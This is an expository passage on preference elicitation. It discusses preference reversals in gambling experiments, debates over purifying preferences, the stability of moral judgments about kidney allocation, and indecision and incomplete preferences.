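When the Wharton students' course values disagreed with their choices between schedules, Budish and Kessler counted the values as wrong. This assumes that both kinds of answer measure the same preference and can differ only by mistake. Decision theorists call this principle procedure invariance, meaning that two equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. Experiments with simple bets show that the principle can fail and tends to fail in one direction.

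In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave students pairs of bets with nearly the same average result, such as these two.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 points, with a chance of 35/36 | 100 points, with a chance of 1/36 | 386 points |
| B | 1,600 points, with a chance of 11/36 | 150 points, with a chance of 25/36 | 385 points |

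The students first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to play it. Many chose A, the safer bet, but asked a higher price for B, the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose bet A over bet B all three times he saw the pair. But he priced B higher every time, at 500, 650 and then 550 points, compared with 400 for A. His ranking stayed the same within each kind of question and reversed between choosing and pricing.

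### How often people reverse

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets and then, after about an hour of other work, priced them. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Indifference doesn't explain these reversals. The students had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4, and their ratings for the safer bet averaged 3.10 when the prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when the prices agreed with it.

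In the second experiment, students gave the highest price they would pay to play each bet. In the third, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. The selling procedure gave them a reason to name honest prices. The experimenter drew a random offer for each bet, and the student received the offer if it was at least as high as his price and played the bet if it was lower. A student who valued a bet at 450 points but asked 550 would miss an offer of 500 he would have liked to accept.

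Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 players, including seven dealers, risked their own money.

| Experiment | Stakes | Price requested | Predicted reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | imaginary | selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | imaginary | buying | 51% | 27% |
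| 14 students | real | selling | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | real | selling | 81% | 10% |
| Casino, unfavourable bets | real | selling | 76% | 20% |

For favourable bets, predicted reversals are given as a percentage of choices of the safer bet, and opposite reversals as a percentage of choices of the long shot. Buying prices produced fewer predicted reversals, mainly because people did not overprice long shots when buying. Buying prices are also a weaker test, because paying for a bet changes what a person can end up with, so the price can differ from the choice without any inconsistency.

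The unfavourable bets help to rule out another explanation, that players asked high prices for long shots because they wanted to keep the bets and play them. With an unfavourable bet, a player stated how much he would pay to get rid of it, so a taste for playing would have made him offer less. Yet players who had chosen the long shot over the safer bet usually offered more to get rid of the long shot. However, the researchers excluded 182 of the 530 pairs of answers about unfavourable bets, mostly because players had priced one bet as if it were favourable.

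Random mistakes can't produce this pattern either. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, whichever question he is answering, and that choices and prices each have their own error rate. Let a be the share of cases in which both answers favour the safer bet and d the share in which both favour the long shot. Let b be the share of predicted reversals and c the share of opposite ones, this time out of all cases. Then

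p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

In the first experiment, a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, so p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value at p = ½. The other two student experiments also give impossible values.

Preference reversals mattered more to economists than to psychologists, because economic theories assume that people choose what they most prefer. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They began with thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the suspicion that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They offered real incentives, allowed participants to say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and had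 economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted, and by the usual measure they were more common with the incentives than without.

### What an elicitation system would conclude

Let u be the utility function of the student who priced B at 550 points the last time he was asked. His choice of A implies u(A) > u(B). A selling price is the amount that is as good to him as the bet, so his prices imply u(A) = u(400 points) and u(B) = u(550 points). Since he prefers more points to fewer, u(B) > u(A). No utility function satisfies both inequalities. A dislike of risk doesn't explain the contradiction, because it would lower his price for B as well as make him favor A.

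A system will recommend A if it asks only for choices and B if it asks only for prices, with a maximum regret of zero either way. It won't detect the conflict in either case, so the designer's choice of questions determines which bet he gets.

The response models used in Bayesian elicitation don't solve the problem, because they assume that wrong answers are random deviations from a fixed utility function. If the student priced B a hundred times, the average would probably be near 550, and the system would become more and more confident that he prefers B. The methods for repairing contradictory constraints, described in the section on prenatal testing, would let the software continue, but only after someone had decided which kind of answer to trust.

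Choices may seem the natural form for a system's questions. *The Construction of Preference* describes a study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that added a third option, a sure amount of money between a person's two prices. For the student, this might be 450 points. He priced B at 550, so if he chooses the 450 points over B, his price for B was too high by the standard of his own choices. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals in the study, and the choices themselves formed a cycle in only 10% of them. So if a system phrases its bound queries as choices, as the car-rental system does, the answers will seldom conflict with those to its comparison queries.

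Choices also have their own bias. In another study that Slovic reviews, people considered two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A transport department could therefore get public support for either programme by choosing the form of the question.

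The psychologists explain the reversals by saying that each question draws attention to different features. Someone pricing a long shot starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. The prize is an easy starting point because it and the price are both in money. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the money prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. When choosing, people tend to rely on the attribute they consider most important, perhaps because it gives them a reason they can defend. If students also do this when they choose between schedules, a comparison may give too much weight to one favourite course. Budish and Kessler's comparisons are still useful evidence, but they aren't a neutral standard for judging the reports.

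### Made on the spot or found with practice

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of recalling existing ones. He quotes Tversky and Thaler's story of three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic's view is closest to the third umpire's, at least for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Most decisions that anyone would build an elicitation system for are of this kind.

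Payne, Bettman and Johnson call people adaptive decision makers because they switch strategies to suit the task, for example when time is short or there are many options. Query theory, developed by Eric Johnson and colleagues, gives a more detailed account, in which people value something by answering a series of questions from memory and recall the most reasons in answer to the first ones. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. According to query theory, the owners first think of reasons to keep the mug, and the others first think of reasons to take the money.

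Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then shifted back, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If this holds more widely, weights elicited while a renter is choosing an apartment may not predict well what she will want next year.

Plott drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. His discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people have coherent preferences but need incentives and experience to discover them. Some market experiments support this hypothesis. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether observed reversals in the first round of an auction. Slovic reports that they and another team eventually eliminated reversals with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

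Those experiments show that people can learn to give consistent answers, but not that the answers reflect preferences they already had. A person who loses money every time two answers conflict has a good reason to change either one. Many of the decisions for which elicitation matters most, such as those about prenatal testing, also offer no chance to practice with repeated feedback.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a quicker way of getting people to reconsider. After the third experiment, they interviewed 11 of the 14 students, pointed out the inconsistency and, if necessary, described a money pump, a losing cycle of trades like the one in the introduction. The experimenter could sell B to the student described above for 550 points, let him exchange it for A, which he says he would rather play, and then buy A back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter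 could repeat the cycle.

Six students changed one or more answers after a little persuasion, and three more changed only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused and said that their original answers reflected their true feelings. One student, looking back at a price he had set, admitted that he hadn't been thinking of the odds at all. Another said he was using two different models and wouldn't change them. Correcting the first student's price looks like correcting a mistake, but it is harder to say that about changing the second student's answers. The nine students' changes are also weak evidence that they discovered preferences they already had, because the interviewer pressed harder the longer a student resisted.

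Consistency isn't always worth this much trouble. *Rationality as a Process* argues that the effort of finding and resolving every inconsistency would probably outweigh the benefit to a person, and few people ever meet someone who trades bets with them in a cycle.

When a decision is worth the effort, an adviser can accept that preferences are constructed and help to construct them well. Slovic and two colleagues compare such an analyst to an architect, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers what is already there. The analyst divides a complex question into separate values, asks about each and combines the answers by a method that the person can inspect. Software could do something similar by asking for both a choice and a price. If both lead to the same recommendation, the form of the question hasn't affected the advice. If they don't, the software can show the user both answers and let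 her decide what to change. Helping to construct preferences gives an adviser more influence than recording answers would. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that doctors who help patients to form preferences must do so consciously, without dominating them.

### Correcting people towards their "true" preferences

Sometimes the person can't be asked again, or gives conflicting answers even after thinking about them. Many behavioural economists would try to infer what she would have preferred had she reasoned without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification, a name they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Its best-known advocates, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, want policies to make people better off by their own judgment. They assess this by what people would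 choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker give the example of a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. They estimate how the patient distorted probabilities and exaggerated losses, then remove both effects to get the utilities of someone who follows expected utility theory.

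Suppose the patient was indifferent between living with her illness and a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death (the numbers are invented). Taken at face value, her answer gives the illness a utility of 0.9. But if her other answers suggest that she gives a 90% chance a weight of only 0.75, the corrected utility is 0.75. The doctor is now considering an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, which has an expected utility of 0.8. Using the uncorrected utility, the doctor would advise against the operation, and using the corrected one, the doctor would recommend it. Yet the patient would have refused the operation if asked, because she wanted at least a 90% chance of full health.

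Infante and colleagues argue that nothing in such data shows that her refusal is a mistake. The survey gave her the probabilities, and if asked, she would have said that a 90% chance was 90%. Her choice looks like a misjudgment of the odds only when compared with a theory that she may never have used.

Their more general argument concerns Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find Joe's true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front of the counter without making any error of reasoning, so his choice depends on the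 display just as Joe's does. If rationality required him to rank the two anyway, he would have to invent a ranking, and there is no reason to think that Joe already had it. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", trapped inside a psychological shell, for which psychology provides no evidence.

The argument works only where a person's reasons don't settle the choice, a possibility discussed in the section on incomplete preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. For example, people often fail to choose the cheapest of several tariffs for identical electricity, and hardly anyone would say that they prefer to pay more. The student who forgot the odds when he priced a bet seems to have made a mistake of this kind.

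*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating two ideas of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether her preferences fit together. A purified preference can then be one that meets standards of coherence, which doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside her. This avoids the psychological objection, but coherence alone can't settle the case of A and B, because the student would be equally coherent whether he lowered his price for B or chose B over A.

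Infante and colleagues offer a more modest alternative, which they call regularisation. The doctor may still need one consistent set of utilities to compare treatments, and can adjust the patient's answers to get it, as long as nobody claims that the result is what she truly wanted. This seems the right description of what elicitation software does. A system that reconciles a person's choice with her price produces a usable model of her, and it should show her which answer it gave more weight.

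### When a preference and a person's good differ

Satisfying even a consistent, well-considered preference may not benefit the person who has it. Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything a person considers relevant, and in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) he criticises attempts to define welfare in terms of such rankings. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why preference and welfare can differ. People can have false beliefs, like the laptop buyer who expected a faster processor to fix her video calls, and they don't always aim at their own benefit. A renter who takes a dark, expensive apartment to be near her sick father gets what she prefers but may well be worse off.

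Hausman holds that preferences are evidence of welfare, and good evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. On this view, contradictory answers are less alarming than they would be if welfare consisted in getting what one prefers, because the adviser can treat them as conflicting evidence and look for more. Hausman also recommends correcting preferences for distortions before relying on them. Replying to him in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise, but maintain that he too relies on an inner rational agent.

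When a system helps someone with her own decision, her preference usually matters in itself, whatever it shows about her welfare. The renter asked for an apartment near her father, and software that steered her to a sunnier one across town would be answering a question she hadn't asked. An agency that decides for people who can't be consulted has more reason to care about welfare directly, but it can't get a neutral measure by asking people how satisfied they are. As Infante and colleagues point out, people asked to judge their lives as a whole give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time, so their answers also depend on how the question is asked.

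## Kidney patients: asking the same moral question ten times

The gamblers in the last section changed their ranking when the form of the question changed. People also change their answers when the question stays the same, as 17 of 115 Wharton students did when they compared the same two schedules twice. A system that asks each question only once can't detect this inconsistency. It matters more when the answers affect other people, and one group of researchers has measured it by asking who should get a kidney.

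### From comparisons to tie-breaking weights

Many patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but isn't a compatible donor. In a kidney exchange, these pairs trade donors, so each patient receives a kidney from another patient's donor. Exchanges use software to find the best set of trades because doing it by hand is too hard. Committees usually decide how much weight the software gives to different patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to derive such weights from the public's moral judgments.

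The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient an allocation policy should and should not consider. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each attribute two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This produced eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each should get the only available kidney. Choosing between two patients is easier than stating weights, and the choices show how people trade attributes off against each other.

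To turn the 8,092 choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each profile a positive score p and assumes that

P(i is chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

This is the logistic response model from the section on prenatal testing, with the logarithm of the score as the utility. In the paper's example, 100 people choose patient a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which give predicted counts of 64, 71 and 59. In the survey, the young, healthy, light-drinking patient scored 1, an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer scored 0.003.

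A score of 0.24 means that about 19% of choices between the first patient and the second would favour the second, not that saving the second is a quarter as important as saving the first. Participants also never compared different numbers of patients, such as two of one profile with three of another. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that help that many.

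In simulations of five years of daily matching, the software found a kidney for about 62% of patients with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The difference was mainly among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, barely changed the results. So the tie-breaking depends on the correct order of the profiles but doesn't need precise scores.

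Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange. Each participant judged each pair only once, so the survey couldn't show whether they would have given the same answers on another day.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. Their attributes were listed in a different order each time, and the patients sometimes swapped sides of the screen. The results cover the participants who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

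Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match her more frequent answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. The minimum is 50%, but a person who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

The table shows four of the six repeated pairs from Study Two. The attributes are years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and weight.

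| Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, 2 dependents, 5 waiting, 30 hours, normal | 5 years, 0 dependents, 3 waiting, 40 hours, overweight | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 25 years, 2 dependents, 5 waiting, 10 hours, normal | 20 years, 1 dependent, 7 waiting, 30 hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| 10 years, 1 dependent, 5 waiting, 20 hours, underweight | 20 years, 0 dependents, 3 waiting, 40 hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
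| 5 years, 0 dependents, 7 waiting, 20 hours, normal | 10 years, 2 dependents, 3 waiting, 30 hours, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The other two pairs were uncontroversial, with a stability of over 99%. In Study One, only one pair really divided the participants, and its stability was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues put instability in controversial cases at about 10–18%, though the averages for these four divisive pairs are between 10% and 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

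Carelessness doesn't explain this well. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. For the pair in the third row, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. The number of differences between the patients didn't matter much either, since the easy pair in the first row differs in all five attributes.

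The closeness of the choice did matter. The researchers estimated each participant's weights from all her answers and used them to calculate a total for each patient. The smaller the difference between the two totals, the less stable her answers were. In the controversial cases, the rank correlation between difference and stability was 0.54. The same pattern seems to hold outside morality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones.

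This complicates efficient elicitation because the better questioning strategies in the earlier cases rely on close questions, which people are least likely to answer the same way twice.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs in Study Two. Models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Some disagreement was inevitable because each model was fitted to only sixty answers. Even for a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

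The researchers take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated participant never wavered, so a person with fixed weights who wavers on close calls would also produce a gap. People probably resemble themselves more than the small difference between 79.6% and 73.4% suggests, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all their sessions, which made those models less noisy.

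### What a weighted sum leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public to find out how people reason about such pairs. They used two of the controversial comparisons from the earlier research. In one, participants chose between an underweight patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years, and a patient without dependents who would gain 20. One participant chose the patient who would gain more years. Another felt that the advantages cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer.

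Many participants said that assigning weights to attributes came closest to what they were doing, but they could only say which weights were larger. Half of them also treated some attributes in ways that a fixed weight per unit can't represent. For one participant, it mattered whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent is an enormous loss whether it happens to one child or two. A model that multiplies the number of dependents by a fixed weight counts the second child as much as the first. The additive model in the introduction avoids this because it can score each level of an attribute separately.

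Some participants also treated attributes as interacting. They thought that dependents should count only if the patient, and so presumably the children, were young. Age and dependents would then have to be in the same group, like the jacket and trousers that should match.

One participant's rule causes a deeper problem. The participant looked first at the years of life gained, and at the number of dependents only if the years were close. Three invented patients illustrate the problem, assuming "close" means a difference of five years or less.

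| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 15 | 1 |
| Z | 10 | 2 |

The rule picks Y over X and Z over Y because the years are close in each pair, so the rule goes by dependents. But it picks X over Z because ten years is not a close difference. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, even if the person makes the same ones every day. Highly stable responses therefore don't guarantee that a utility model fits.

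Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that can learn thresholds and some interactions, and fitted them to the data from the ten-session studies. In one participant's model, years gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The new models predicted 90% of choices in Study Two, compared with 89% for an ordinary weighted sum. A weighted sum can evidently predict most choices without describing the reasons for them. That may be enough for a general forecast, but when a choice depends on an interaction, relying on a weighted sum could give the kidney to the wrong patient by the person's own standards.

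### Noise or a change of mind

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then decided they might indicate a patient's quality of life after the transplant. This looks more like learning than noise. Others wanted information the descriptions left out. Someone who imagines a patient's dependents as toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday may change her answer without changing her values.

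The same group studied such changes on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), with 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six repeated pairs, and was again higher for difficult pairs.

Agreement between models declined as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that some people's weights shifted. If people had fixed weights and answered with random noise, models from sessions a week apart should agree as well as models from sessions two days apart. However, the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.12, so time explains little of the disagreement.

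Some participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about most, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

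Earlier work on other moral questions suggests that reasoned changes of mind are not the main explanation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people three times, 6–8 days apart, about dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice a few people to save others. Between 8% and 20% switched sides. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about morality and found that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain why people's answers changed.

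A person may also have no preference in the first place. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings that developers collect to train language models. One person had rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Those ratings seem unlikely to reflect a considered view. The stakes are much clearer with kidney patients, but some participants may still have been indifferent or unable to decide, a possibility discussed in the next section.

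### What one round of answers can support

Answers to easy questions need little checking. If 99% of them stay the same when the questions are repeated, a system can safely treat them as constraints. Boerstler and colleagues accept surveying people only once when preferences are clear or when 80–90% stability is enough, as it may be for choosing a snack. For decisions about kidneys, they want researchers to repeat the difficult questions.

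As a rough calculation, suppose a system asks ten close questions, and the person gives her usual answer to each with a probability of 86%, independently of the others. She will give her usual answer to all ten only 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). The other 78% of the time, a system that treats her answers as strict constraints will rule out the preferences behind at least one of her usual answers. A response model reduces this error, but only if someone has estimated how often people change their answers, which requires asking the same question more than once.

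Asking each close question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate from 14% to about 5%. For someone who gives her usual answer only 60% of the time, the rate would fall only from 40% to 35%. Repetition is therefore least effective for people whose answers are very inconsistent, though it does identify them.

Repeating the whole survey is also expensive. In the larger study, a session took about 22 minutes and participants earned $12 an hour, so each extra session cost about $4.40 a person. Dropout was a bigger problem, as only 132 of the 1,410 participants completed all five sessions with valid answers. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average, so the published figures may understate how unstable most people's answers are. Repeating only a few close questions would be much cheaper, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of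 repeated items can be informative.

Once a system has several answers, it has to combine them. Averaging makes sense if the answers vary randomly around a fixed preference, but it can give a badly wrong result if the person has changed her mind. Suppose the laptop buyer from the introduction gives speed a weight of 0.2 in the first week, when D is best for her, and 0.8 in the second, when A is best. Her average weight is 0.5, so the system would recommend B, which wasn't best for her in either week.

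A stability score doesn't show this difference, because five answers for A followed by five for B give 50%, the same as alternating between A and B. So the system should keep the order of the answers. If it finds a lasting switch, it can ask her about it, as it can when a choice and a price conflict. The later answer should count if she has thought of a new reason, but the earlier one is the better guide if she was tired by then. If she gives no explanation, any rule for choosing between the answers, including averaging them, is the designer's assumption.

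### Whether instability cancels out in a group

A policy for a whole country doesn't need to match any one person's preferences, so perhaps individual wavering doesn't matter. If each person departs from her usual answer with probability e, whichever patient she favours, and a share p of people favour patient A, the expected share of answers for A is

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.14, a true majority of 60% would show up as 57%. Random wavering makes majorities look smaller but doesn't reverse them, so a large enough survey would still identify the patient most people prefer.

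Boerstler and colleagues doubt that aggregation is so safe. In the pair in the third row of the table, 52.9% of answers favoured patient A, and they say the instability makes it hard to be certain that A is the group's choice. But the small sample is at least as much of a problem as the instability, because with only 52 participants, chance differences in who took part could easily move that figure by about five points. The researchers analysed stability person by person and did not test whether the group's overall judgment changed between sessions, so their results neither support nor refute the reply.

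The reply fails if people waver more in one direction than the other, or if those who waver hold different views from those who don't. Ghafouri and colleagues found the second pattern in ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. On a scale from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

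This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. Judgments about chatbot requests may not behave like judgments about patients. But the result shows that researchers can't just assume inconsistency cancels out.

How unstable answers affect tie-breaking in a kidney exchange depends on the kind of instability. Random wavering would pull the Bradley–Terry scores closer together but mostly leave the profiles in the same order, and the simulations suggest that the order is what matters. If people who waver tend to favour different patients than people who don't, the order could depend on how much weight the waverers' answers are given.

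## When people decline to choose: indecision and incomplete preferences

The surveys about kidney patients recorded which patient each participant chose, but some participants may have picked one only because they had to. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let some participants decline to choose. Participants read about two patients who needed the only available kidney, and learned that the one who didn't get it would probably die within a year. They saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. In the first study, 62 people could choose either patient or "flip a coin", and another 60 had to choose a patient. Both groups saw the same 15 pairs.

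The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. Depending on the pair, between 7 and 35 of the 62 people did so. The table shows how often each group favoured the more popular patient in each pair.

| | Answers for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin not offered | 83.4% |
| Coin offered, coin answers ignored | 88.7% |
| Coin offered, each coin answer counted as half a vote for each patient | 77.3% |

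If people flipped the coin only when they were evenly torn, the last row should match the first. If they had the same leanings when they chose the coin as when they picked a patient, the second row should match the first. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses, but their test overstates the certainty because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent. Assuming the two groups held similar views, people who chose the coin would have split about 71 to 29 if forced to pick a patient. Many of them therefore leaned towards one patient but didn't want that to decide who lived.

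The clearest example is a pair of kidney patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. They may have thought a coin flip was fairer than deciding on such a trivial difference, or they may have wanted to avoid responsibility. A system that learned only from forced choices would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time, even though most people chose a coin flip when they could.

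### Which explanations fitted

In the second study, 132 people each answered 40 randomly generated questions, again with the coin available. The researchers set aside the 26 who never used it. For each of the other 106, they fitted several models to half of the person's answers and tested them on the other half. Five of the models represent explanations of indecision from psychology, philosophy and economics, each with a threshold λ that varies by person. The last column shows the typical fit as the probability that a model gave to a person's actual answer.

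| Explanation | The person flips a coin when | Best model for | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | the patients' utilities differ by less than λ | 29 people | 43% |
| Large difference | their utilities differ by more than λ | 11 | 41% |
| Both too bad | both utilities are below λ | 8 | 41% |
| Both too good | both utilities are above λ | 22 | 44% |
| Conflict | neither patient is better on every attribute by at least λ | 0 | 39% |

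These models extend the logistic response model from the section on prenatal testing. Each of the three possible answers gets a score S, and its probability is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all three. In the small-difference model, the scores are u(A) − u(B) for patient A, u(B) − u(A) for patient B and λ for the coin. With λ = 1 and a difference of 0.2 in A's favour, the person flips the coin 57% of the time, picks A 26% of the time and B 17%. If the difference grows to 2, the person picks A 72% of the time and flips the coin 27%.

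No single explanation fits everyone, and the typical probabilities are so close together that twenty test answers are weak evidence of why any one person flipped the coin. A neural network was the best model for another 30 people, but its typical probability was only 32%, compared with 33% for random guessing, because it often fitted chance patterns in the first twenty answers. The conflict model did badly, which is surprising because people often find it hard to choose when each option has its own advantages. But this version predicts a coin flip even if one patient is far better on two attributes and slightly worse on the third.

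McElfresh and colleagues also fitted the models to the answers of 132 people who could not choose to flip a coin, assuming they were sometimes undecided but had to answer anyway. The small-difference and large-difference models predicted these answers equally well, although they explain indecision in opposite ways, so forced choices evidently can't reveal why someone was undecided.

### A gap is not a tie

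All five models assume that the person has a utility function, so she could in principle rank the patients even when she flips a coin. But her preferences may be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs she neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good. Many philosophical examples involve careers. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law. Someone might reasonably be unwilling to say that either is at least as good as the other.

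The usual way to distinguish this from indifference is the small-improvement argument:

1. Suppose she is indifferent between the law career and the clarinet career.
2. She prefers the law career with an extra $1,000 a year to the same career without it.
3. She should then prefer the better-paid law career to the clarinet career, since it is better than something equally good.
4. But she still can't choose between them, so she was not indifferent in the first place.

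With a real tie, any improvement would settle the matter. With a gap, a small one often doesn't.

The third step assumes that preferences are transitive. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument therefore works only for someone who already has a reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. The coin experiment shows why this matters. Suppose a person values both careers at 10, and the law career at 10.5 after a raise, but treats any difference below 1 as too small to act on. She will decline to choose both before and after the raise, even though her utility function is complete.

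An interviewer can check for this by asking her to choose between the two law careers. If she flips a coin there too, the raise was too small to be informative. A difference of one drink a week would fail this check for most of the participants in the kidney study. The check isn't perfect, because a difference of $1,000 is easier to see between two otherwise identical jobs than between law and music.

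Another objection is that the word "better" may be vague. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument can't distinguish options that are truly incomparable from cases where it is indeterminate whether one is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. An adviser doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either view there is no hidden ranking for another question to uncover.

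Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that they are incomparable. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues for a fourth relation, in which two options are "on a par". Besides the small-improvement argument, she uses a chaining argument. Applied to her example of accounting and skydiving, it might start with a miserable skydiving job that is clearly worse than a good accounting job. If we improve the skydiving job in tiny steps, and no tiny step can make two comparable jobs incomparable, then even an excellent skydiving job remains comparable with the accounting job. Critics can reply that arguments by tiny steps are unreliable, since a similar one would prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

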